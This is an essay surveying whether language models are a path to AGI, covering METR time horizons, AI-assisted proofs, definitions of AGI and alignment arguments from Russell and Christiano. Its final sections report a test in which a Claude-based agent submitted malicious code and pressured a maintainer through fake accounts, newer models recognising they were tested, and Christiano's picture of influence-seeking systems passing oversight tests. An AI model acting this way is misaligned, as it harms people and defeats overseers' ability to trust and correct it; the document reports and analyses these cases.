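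Gary Marcus, who has long wanted to combine neural networks with symbolic AI, wrote in 2022 that deep learning was hitting a wall. He is more careful about the latest results. In *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop*, Marcus (2026) writes that a system that had just produced a large batch of new theorems "could be a legitimate step toward AGI", or could be a clever use of a proof checker and artificial training data that would not work outside mathematics. He complains that OpenAI published too little about its methods for anyone to tell which.

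### Not enough, or a dead end?

In 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published a report on the future of the field that included a survey. According to Gizmodo's *AI Experts Say We're on the Wrong Path to Achieving Human-Like AI*, 76% of 475 respondents said that scaling up current approaches would not be enough to produce AGI.

Gizmodo's headline is a much stronger claim than the survey's finding. Researchers should start somewhere else if language models are a dead end, but they should keep them and add what is missing if the models are only insufficient alone. A respondent who expected language models combined with reinforcement learning and better memory to produce AGI within five years could have voted with the 76%.

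The named critics range between these two positions. Marcus wants to add symbolic methods, which doesn't require discarding anything. Voss and Jovanović want a different kind of system, though they think carefully checked answers from language models could help teach it. LeCun and Sutton come closest to the dead-end view, but LeCun accepts that the models are useful.

The two positions also need different evidence. The "not enough" view needs only one example of an important ability that more pretraining fails to improve. The dead-end view implies that nothing people add to a language model will take it much further, which is a risky claim because people are trying new additions every month.

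### The record of late 2026

METR, a non-profit evaluator, measures a model's *time horizon*, which is the length of task that the model completes half the time. A task's length is the time it takes a skilled person. Most of the tasks involve software.

| When | Model | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Best public model | About 1 hour |
| Late 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | About 5 hours |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours |
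| November 2026 | Best public models | Up to 27 hours, on new and harder tasks |

The last row comes from *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which estimates that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. Even people close to the data have found the horizon's growth hard to predict. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours within weeks, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) Cotra called her forecasts for software much too conservative. November's figure is quite close to her original guess, but METR had changed the tasks by then, so it is hard to say which of her judgements was better.

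The trend in METR's time horizons is better established than any single estimate. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks that long. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data with more realistic uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

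Mathematics provides another kind of evidence. On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis with Anthropic's models. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) says the proof is 17.4 million lines of code for the proof checker Lean. ("Stochastic parrots" is a dismissive name for language models, coined in 2021, and Aaronson was being sarcastic.) In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that the maintainers of Lean and its mathematical library verified the proof.

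Three days later Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the late 1970s about how hard certain formulas are to compute. For a table of numbers with *a* and *b* in the top row and *c* and *d* in the bottom row, the *determinant* is *ad* − *bc* and the *permanent* is *ad* + *bc*. For a table with 20 rows and 20 columns, each formula has about 2.4 × 10^18 terms. The minus signs in the determinant allow a shortcut that takes only thousands of steps. The conjecture is that the permanent has no comparable shortcut, so the number of additions and multiplications it requires grows faster than any fixed power of the table's size.

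Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) called this result the most important of the year in its field, for now, and Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* covered both proofs in December. The two proofs are distinct. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, compares their lower bounds on the number of operations, and Anthropic's is slightly higher.

These proofs avoid two common problems with benchmarks. The answers could not have leaked into the training text, because nobody had them, and a proof checker tests only whether a proof is valid, regardless of its style. The proofs also show that LeCun's calculation was wrong to treat errors as permanent. A proof of 17.4 million lines would be hopeless if that were true, but a system that can check its work can fix its errors. Voss and Jovanović's claim that language models "fundamentally lack robust reasoning" is also hard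 to maintain, at least for the systems people now build around these models.

Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, calls the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but points out that Alpöge guided the work over several months and that an AGI would not have needed him. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that a proof should give people insight and that these proofs don't. Both are good reasons not to call the systems mathematicians in the full sense. Neither does much to support the view that next-word prediction was a dead end, because if it were, the systems should not have been able to produce these proofs even with guidance.

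METR's newer tasks show more clearly what models still lack. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design evaluations of AI, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results fit Epoch AI's warning in *Have AI capabilities accelerated* that the recent acceleration is concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer.

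### How much of this is next-word prediction?

None of these systems is only a next-word predictor. After pretraining a model, developers apply reinforcement learning and give it tools, such as Lean or a computer for running programs. Someone could therefore argue that the record proves the critics right, since they had said all along that something else was needed.

OpenAI's loss figures partly support this reading. Mowshowitz notes that pretraining hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period must have come from later training and the shift to models that reason before answering. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist points to a similar pattern across companies. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, and Anthropic's did in late 2025.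 Nostalgebraist suspects that each change simply marks the arrival of large-scale reinforcement learning.

The opposite reading is that the additions mostly bring out abilities the model had already gained from next-word prediction. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, writes in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that the field's varied methods are mostly "harnessing" the intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data. Progress in pretraining has also sped up again. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, find that OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025, and the most striking mathematical results came during this faster period.

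Reinforcement learning needed a pretrained model to start from, because training can only favour correct answers if the model sometimes produces one. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens. An untrained network that picks tokens at random will produce that answer about once in 10^47 attempts, so it would never receive a reward to learn from. A pretrained model that is right 1% of the time receives one about every hundred attempts. AlphaZero could start from random play because even a badly played game of chess ends in a result, whereas a random string of words almost never ends in a proof.

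Next-word prediction seems to have been necessary in practice for what followed, but not sufficient. The 76% may well have been right about scaling alone, but abandoning language models in 2025 because of their answer would have been a serious mistake. The approach may still stall at driving, at work that requires judgement, or at learning on the job. LeCun and Sutton could then turn out to be right that it falls short of general intelligence, even though they were too pessimistic about the progress it would make along the way.

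Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that better algorithms have contributed more to recent growth in capabilities than computation has. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that his colleague Sam McCandlish said most of the Claude models released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that were the most capable of their time. These statements also complicate the popular idea that the companies simply made everything bigger. They are compatible with the Bitter Lesson if the new algorithms are general ways of learning more from the same computation, but would count against it if the algorithms work by building in what experts know about particular subjects. Companies keep most of these details secret, so outsiders can't easily tell which is the case.

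### Projects that aimed at the right problem

Several groups tried to avoid proxies like next-word prediction and work on what they considered the real problem. Around 2013, for example, Frank Guerin, a computer scientist at the University of Aberdeen, argued in *The "right" problem for AI* that researchers should model how infants learn. He wanted to put a simulated infant in a world with realistic physics, give it blocks and rattles, and have it go through the stages of development that psychologists observe in babies. People build everything they learn later on what they learn in infancy, so a shortcut to the later stages would probably fail.

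He called language understanding and machine translation wrong problems because they rely on common sense, and researchers did not yet know how a machine could acquire it. He accepted that work on language might produce something useful for a future AI, but he did not expect human-level competence in language until somebody had worked out how a machine could learn common sense.

That belief was sensible in 2013, and Lenat had held a similar one about reading. Language models then learned to translate fluently without ever handling physical objects. Guerin might reply that they did learn common sense from text, either before they could translate fluently or at the same time. If so, he was right that language requires common sense but wrong about where a machine could get it. A simulated infant might still be a good way to learn the physical skills that LeCun finds missing.

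Jeff Hawkins, known for the PalmPilot handheld computer, argued in *On Intelligence* (2004) that the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, works by constantly predicting what it will sense next. In 2005 he co-founded Numenta to build software on this principle. Its networks copied much more of the brain's anatomy than ordinary neural networks do, and learned continuously from a stream of data. Their best-known practical use was spotting anomalies, such as odd readings from a computer server. Hawkins had picked prediction as the central problem more than a decade before large language models, but he thought the way to solve it was to follow the cortex closely. In the 2020s Numenta was selling techniques for running language models built by others faster.

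Ben Goertzel, another of the three people who coined the term AGI, tried to build all the parts of a mind and make them work together. His company Webmind employed more than a hundred people in the late 1990s and collapsed in 2001, when the dot-com boom ended. OpenCog, an open-source project he helped to start in 2008, stored knowledge in one large network of weighted links. Programs for logical reasoning, learning and directing attention all operated on this network. Goertzel expected general intelligence to emerge from these programs helping each other when they got stuck.

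This theory implies that a half-finished system may show hardly any of the intelligence of a finished one. OpenCog's developers could therefore attribute weak results to the parts they had not yet built. Next-word prediction had the advantage that every version did something, and anyone could see that the next version did it better.

These projects had very little money, and Voss and Jovanović think that AGI may be missing because nobody has combined the right theory with adequate funding. But research on next-word prediction also began with little money. In 2018, OpenAI trained the first GPT model for about a month on eight graphics processors, which a university department could have managed. The large sums came later, after researchers had found that small models improved as they were made larger. Money helps to explain how far language models got, but it doesn't explain why their early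 results attracted investors and those of the other projects mostly did not.

### Stepping stones

In *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* (2015), the computer scientists Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman argued that the steps towards an ambitious goal rarely resemble the goal. The engineers who developed vacuum tubes were not trying to build a computer, and a person who set out to build one in 1850 would have had no reason to start with vacuum tubes. Anyone who judges each step by how much it looks like the goal will therefore reject most of the steps that lead there.

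Their favourite example comes from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing the ones they liked from a set of variations. Stanley once bred a convincing car from another user's picture of an alien face. The alien's eyes moved down and became the wheels. He had not been looking for a car, and would probably not have started with an alien face if he had.

They also had evidence from experiments, including one that used simulated evolution to produce a robot that could get through a maze. When the program favoured robots that finished close to the exit, it solved a difficult maze in 3 of 40 runs, because the robots got stuck in dead ends near the exit. When it ignored the exit and favoured robots that ended up somewhere new, it succeeded in 39 of 40.

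The history of language models is a good argument against Voss and Jovanović, who wanted every piece of work to be a step in a detailed plan for AGI. The modern language model grew out of machine translation, which was on Guerin's list of wrong problems, and it ran on graphics processors developed for video games. A plan for AGI written in 2000 would not have included both.

But the argument is much more useful for explaining the past than for deciding what to do next. Most work that looks nothing like general intelligence has nothing to do with it, and people tell the story of the alien face because the face became a car. The maze experiment has a similar limitation. When Stanley and Lehman removed the outer wall, so that robots could wander off in any direction, the search for novelty succeeded in only about one run in twenty, because there were too many new places to go and nearly all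 of them were useless.

Language models are also an awkward example for anyone who distrusts objectives, because researchers made great progress by spending years improving a single measure, how well a model predicts the next word. Stanley and Lehman accept that objectives work when the next steps are already known, but someone must first find a good measure, and their theory provides no way to recognise one. A funder who took the theory seriously in 2013 would have had about as much reason to support Guerin's simulated infant as a program that guessed the next word.

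## Whether general intelligence is the right target

The term AGI caught on among researchers who thought their colleagues were solving the wrong problem. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* (2024), Melanie Mitchell explains that in the late 1990s and early 2000s, some computer scientists were frustrated by projects like Deep Blue and wanted to return to the original goal of broadly capable machines. Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI at the time, considered the term pejorative because it implied that everyone else was wasting their time. She adds that many narrow goals, such as playing games, later helped the field.

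Some critics now make the same complaint about AGI. If they are right, a better proxy won't help much, because the target itself is badly chosen.

### One system, three verdicts

Researchers and companies define AGI in ways that give different verdicts on the same machine. Here are three definitions, applied to the leading models of late 2025:

| Definition | What it requires | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
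| OpenAI's charter | Outperforming people at most economically valuable work | Not AGI. The best system succeeded on 2.5% of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Matching a well-educated adult in ten cognitive abilities | Not AGI. GPT-5 scored 57%. |
| Chen and colleagues | Breadth and depth comparable to an individual person's | Already AGI |

The disagreement is not mainly about what the models could do. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) adapted tests that psychologists use on people and scored ten abilities out of ten points each. GPT-5 got at least nine points for general knowledge, for reading and writing, and for mathematics. It got none for storing new long-term memories, a deficit they compare to amnesia.

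According to Johnson's account for the University of California, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* that it is unfair to require a machine to know everything or solve every problem, since no person can. They also deny that slow learning counts against intelligence, since a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took a single year. François Chollet would take nearly the opposite view of slow learning, because he defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skill.

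Philosophers who discussed the article on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* were mostly unconvinced. Daniel Story noticed that Chen and colleagues first define AGI by the cognitive tasks people can do, then call it a bias to include the ones that need a body. Tim Maudlin argued that behaviour is good evidence of intelligence in a person because we know that a human brain produced it, but weaker evidence in a machine that a large team of engineers built to produce that behaviour. Chess has the same problem as a test of intelligence, and Maudlin's argument extends it to every test. His argument is a fair reason for caution, but it gets harder to apply as the tasks get more varied, because a trick that worked for all of them would have to be very general.

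Other definitions would produce further verdicts. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) sorts the definitions into four families and finds none of them workable on its own. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that even the definition based on psychological tests, one of the more precise, doesn't settle whether a system qualifies if it performs only when prompted.

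A vague definition of AGI need not stop researchers from making progress, since those who train language models can measure the loss every day without agreeing on what AGI is. The definition matters much more when somebody has to decide whether AGI has been achieved. OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly agreed that OpenAI would have achieved AGI only once it had systems that could generate at least $100 billion in profits. Hendrycks and colleagues object that the iPhone also makes billions and nobody thinks it is generally intelligent. Governments that write AGI into their rules would have the same difficulty deciding what counts, since the definition would determine which systems the rules cover.

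### Why a half-built mind might look worthless

Even if researchers agreed on a definition of general intelligence, they might be unable to tell whether a project was getting closer to it. *Why is evaluating partial progress toward human-level AGI so hard?* (Goertzel and Wigmore, 2011) reports that every proposed test of partial progress divided the field. For example, some researchers thought that only a system well on the way to AGI could make coffee in a stranger's kitchen, while others thought a narrow program could probably do it.

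Their explanation starts from *cognitive synergy*, the idea behind Goertzel's OpenCog that a mind's components have to help each other. If a mind had ten components, for instance, a system with eight of them would be badly impaired, and one with six or seven could hardly do anything. They call an ability "tricky" if it depends sensitively on the details of how a system is built.

*Tricky cognitive synergy* adds the stronger claim that, for any given task, some much simpler program will outperform the unfinished general system. It argues that this is plausible because a component that must cooperate with nine others is harder to build than one that works alone.

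A toy calculation shows what would follow. Suppose each of ten components has a quality between 0 and 1, and overall ability is the product of all ten:

| Quality of every component | Overall ability |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.1% |
| 0.80 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 60% |
| 1.00 | 100% |

A general system whose components have all reached 0.80 scores only 11% on the test. A rival program that has none of the components, and could never acquire them, might score 30% through some trick. It would stay ahead until the general system's components all reached about 0.89, and a funder who compared scores before then would back the wrong project.

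Goertzel and Wigmore concluded that developers "shouldn't worry all that much" about impressive intermediate results. But a hopeless project would get the same low scores. If one component is missing and nobody knows how to build it, the product is zero, however good the other nine are. The theory can therefore explain why a promising project might score low, but a low score is still no reason for optimism. Goertzel and Wigmore admitted they had proved nothing and said they would celebrate if somebody found a good measure.

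Recent systems have made steady measured progress, including on METR's time horizons, but that does not by itself refute the idea that abilities multiply. If ten components each improve by about 7%, their product roughly doubles (1.07^10 ≈ 1.97), so multiplying abilities could produce steady doubling as long as all ten can keep growing. The stronger claim has done much worse, because general-purpose language models now beat single-task programs at a great many tasks, even though most researchers think the models are unfinished. It is hard to save the theory by calling language models a narrow trick, since they can write software, translate and prove theorems.

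In the comments below the 2011 post, a reader suggested the Hutter Prize, a contest for compressing text, as a measure that nobody could game. Goertzel replied that people could make small gains by tweaking existing methods, that dramatic progress would be extremely hard, and that "intermediate progress may not be feasible". Compressing text is the same problem as predicting it, and researchers then made intermediate progress on it for years. However, Goertzel called the discussion "hand-wavy", and nobody in 2011 had good evidence either way.

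Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, applied something like the toy calculation to real scores. Hendrycks and colleagues had averaged the ten abilities, so a high score in mathematics could make up for a zero in memory. Fourati also calculated the geometric mean, the tenth root of the product, which lowers GPT-5's score from 58% to 16%. The 16% is somewhat arbitrary, because the zero for memory would make the whole product zero, so Fourati replaced it with one millionth. Replacing it with 1% would have given about 39%.

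He therefore prefers a combined measure that averages over several ways of penalising weak abilities. GPT-4 scores 7% on this measure and GPT-5 scores 24%. A measure that penalises gaps heavily can therefore still show progress between two unfinished systems, which is more than Goertzel and Wigmore expected.

Google DeepMind's framework of March 2026 avoids the problem by keeping the components separate. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, list eight basic faculties: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. They add problem solving and social cognition, which combine several of the others. They propose to evaluate a system in three stages:

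1. Give it a wide range of private, independently checked tasks for each faculty.
2. Give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education.
3. Work out what percentage of those people the system beats on each faculty.

The result is a profile of ten scores. In the toy example, a system with every component at 0.80 would get ten fairly good scores instead of one very low one. A narrow program could still do well on a single faculty, which is one reason Burnell and colleagues want several kinds of task for each faculty.

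So far the framework is mostly a plan. The published profiles describe three hypothetical systems, and according to the paper, good tests are scarce for learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition. Critics of language models, such as Voss and Jovanović, think continual learning and self-monitoring are exactly what the models lack, so the framework can't yet settle whether they are right.

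### Many goals instead of one

A goal can be perfectly clear and still be a bad one. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, argue that AGI makes it harder for researchers to choose good goals. They describe six traps, which they think talk of AGI makes worse:

- *Illusion of Consensus*: people use the same word and assume that they want the same thing.
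- *Supercharging Bad Science*: vague concepts lead to claims that nobody can refute, as when researchers describe a model's ability to connect objects with their surroundings as "imagination".
- *Presuming Value-Neutrality*: researchers treat the choice of which abilities matter as purely technical, when it is partly political and ethical.
- *Goal Lottery*: money, fashion or luck decides which goal people adopt.
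- *Generality Debt*: developers rely on a system being general so that they can put off deciding what it is for.
- *Normalized Exclusion*: the people a technology affects, and experts from other fields, get little say in what researchers aim for.

They recommend making goals more specific, setting more of them, and having a wider group of people choose them. This could mean spreading computing power among different approaches instead of using most of it for AGI.

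The history of neural networks supports Blili-Hamelin and colleagues. Most of the field neglected neural networks for decades, while companies invested heavily in expert systems. A little more funding for neural networks would have been cheap insurance against the favored approach failing. But most of the traps the paper describes can arise without AGI as a goal. Chess programmers were already pursuing ratings for their own sake in the 1970s, long before anyone used the term. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues claim only that pursuing AGI makes such problems worse, which is plausible but hard to measure.

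They also consider the reply that AGI just needs a better definition. They admit they can't rule this out, but they think the word now has a cultural significance that no careful definition will remove. If the field must have one overarching goal, they suggest supporting and benefiting human beings. That goal is hard to object to, but people disagree about what benefits human beings at least as much as they disagree about intelligence, so the first trap would remain.

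Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, object to the word "general". Yann LeCun is one of the co-authors. They argue that people are specialised animals who can't see their own blind spots. Even Magnus Carlsen is good at chess only in comparison with other people, since it is not particularly difficult to write a program that plays far better. (The psychologist Alison Gopnik goes further and told Scientific American that there is "no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural".)

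They propose aiming for *superhuman adaptable intelligence*, which could learn to exceed people at anything people can do, and could also learn useful tasks that people can't do. They would measure it by how quickly a system learns something new. They expect specialized systems to do best, and would use separate machines for protein folding and laundry folding.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, replied that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. He thinks a brain is extremely general because it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that nobody has unlimited time or memory, and that people can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. Both claims could be true, in which case the dispute is mostly about what "general" should mean.

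The argument for specialists relies partly on the *No Free Lunch theorem*, which implies that no learning method beats any other when averaged over every possible problem. For example, someone who sees 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 will expect a 0 next. But half of all possible sequences that begin this way continue with a 1, so on average the guess does no better than a coin toss. The theorem is correct, but nobody needs a machine that copes with every possible sequence. The problems people care about come from one world, where patterns tend to continue, and a system that learns about that world from one task can often use that knowledge in another. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that training on several tasks can help when the tasks share a structure. How much structure they share has to be found by experiment, and language models are some evidence that they share a lot.

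Their target also has some of the faults they find in AGI. They leave others to define which tasks are useful, and a machine that could learn to beat people at anything people do would satisfy most definitions of AGI. The real change is to measure how fast a system learns rather than what it can do, as Chollet had already recommended.

A more radical proposal is to stop testing machines on their own. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues argue in *Position*, a 2026 conference paper, that the usual practice of testing machines against people implicitly makes replacing people the goal. They want researchers to measure what people and AI achieve together.

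Testing systems alone can rank them differently from testing them with a person. Suppose one system solves 80% of a set of problems, but a person working with it never catches its mistakes because they look so convincing. The team also scores 80%. Another system solves 70% but says when it is unsure, which lets the person solve two-thirds of the rest, and that team scores 90%. Someone who tests the systems without a person will pick the first, and developers will learn to build more like it.

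Such tests are slow and expensive, and the results depend on which people take part. They also work only while the person contributes something, because a machine so good that a partner could add nothing would score the same in a team as it does alone. But one can accept these limits and still find it odd to develop a tool mostly by testing it without its users.

### The case for one ambitious goal

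The best-known attempt to organise research around AGI came out of a 2009 workshop at the University of Tennessee. *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012) adopted a criterion from Nils Nilsson, an early leader of the field, who thought human-level AI would imply that machines could do most of the tasks people do for pay. He wanted "general-purpose, educable systems" that could learn any of those jobs, rather than thousands of special-purpose programs.

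On this view, the goal of general intelligence is useful because it rules out shortcuts. A researcher with a narrower goal might have called Deep Blue or IBM's Watson a success and stopped there. Deep Blue could not apply its chess skill to anything else without a lot of reprogramming. Watson beat two champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* but missed a question about Chicago's airports that any frequent flier could have answered. Adams and colleagues thought that moving Watson to insurance or call-centre work would require the equivalent of brain surgery.

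They also hoped that a common goal would let separate groups compare results and build on each other's work, and they called the lack of a common framework "the greatest impediment to progress". That argument looks weak now, because AI has made enormous progress without such a framework. Nilsson's preference for a single system that can learn many jobs has held up much better, and language models developed more like such a system than like a collection of specialists. This doesn't prove that the goal of AGI led to language models, since many of the steps towards them came from people who were not thinking about AGI.

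### Capability without benefit

Stuart Russell, co-author of the field's standard textbook, argues in his 2019 book *Human Compatible* that even if researchers agree on a definition of general intelligence and build a machine that meets it, they may still have solved the wrong problem. AI adopted what he calls the *standard model*, in which people supply the objectives and a machine is intelligent to the extent that its actions can be expected to achieve them. Economics and control theory work in much the same way.

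Russell objects that people can't write down everything they care about. King Midas asked for everything he touched to turn to gold, and that included his food. A weak machine with an incomplete objective does little damage, but a more capable one will find more extreme ways to achieve it and will be more likely to harm whatever its owners forgot to mention. A perfect solution to the problem the field set itself could therefore be a disastrous error of the third kind.

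Russell wants machines that aim to give people what they want, but are uncertain what that is and learn about it from how people behave. One advantage is that such a machine has a reason to let people stop it. Suppose it thinks there is a 60% chance that its plan is worth 10 to its owner and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. If it goes ahead, the average value is

0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2.

If the machine shows the owner the plan first, and the owner correctly stops the plan when it is bad, the average value is 0.6 × 10 = 6. A machine that is certain of its objective gains nothing by showing the plan first.

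This depends on the owner's judgement. If the owner decides wrongly a fraction *e* of the time, the average value becomes 6 − 10*e*. At *e* = 0.4 it falls back to 2, and the machine gains nothing by asking. That would be a serious limitation for machines whose plans people can't follow.

Language models depart from the standard model in one respect, because nobody writes down their whole objective. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, people rate a model's answers and training makes highly rated answers more likely. This uses people's behaviour to learn what they want, as Russell recommended. But during training the ratings become a score to maximise, which brings back much of the original problem.

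Paul Christiano, who helped invent this method, describes where it might lead in a 2019 essay, *What failure looks like*. He contrasts goals that are easy to measure with the goals people actually have, which are harder to measure. Somebody who wants to persuade Bob to vote for Alice can try many approaches and see which works. Helping Bob decide whether to vote for Alice is much harder to do by trial and error, because no quick result shows whether he chose well. Similarly, it is easier to reduce reported crime than actual crime, and easier to make people feel more certain than to help them know more.

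Christiano expects machine learning to widen this gap because it is so good at improving whatever people can measure. Companies, police forces and governments would improve their figures, at first by doing their jobs better and later by deceiving people. There might never be a moment when everyone agreed that something had gone wrong. This is Goodhart's law applied to a whole society. The second half of the essay describes a more sudden failure, in which training produces systems that seek influence and behave well only while doing so helps them gain it.

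Christiano's Hinton Lectures, given in Toronto in November 2026, were much more urgent. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes his estimate that the chance of an AI takeover within three years is "something like a coin flip" if development continues as rapidly as possible. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that Christiano and his host, Geoffrey Hinton, regard training on human ratings as a temporary measure because it rewards AI for a high score rather than for helping people. Hinton compared supervising a much more intelligent system to asking a five-year-old to supervise a tough adult.

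The main reply is that developers can correct such gaps as they find them. For example, they can change the ratings if a model learns to flatter people, and write better checks if it cheats on programming tasks. Christiano partly agrees. In his 2019 essay, he says people will manage for a while by improving the measures. In a later interview, summarized in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he expects better graders to help for the next few generations of models. But he gives no single current approach better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence. He therefore disagrees with the optimists mostly about how long the repairs will keep working.

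One incident from 2026 provides evidence for both sides. During a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, an agent based on Anthropic's Claude submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure the maintainer because the maintainer was in its way. When the institute replayed the scenario, the model attacked no less often after being told that the target was a real and unrelated person. Asked separately, it often said that such an attack would be harmful. The model could evidently give the right answer about what people would want without acting on it, as critics of training on ratings would expect.

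Newer Claude models attacked less often in the same scenario, as one would hope if developers were fixing problems as they appeared. But they also said more often that they were being tested, and the lower attack rate alone can't show whether they would also attack less often when they didn't suspect a test. Christiano had warned in his 2019 essay that selecting systems for seeming nice could make matters worse, because an influence-seeking system would learn to pass whatever test people used.
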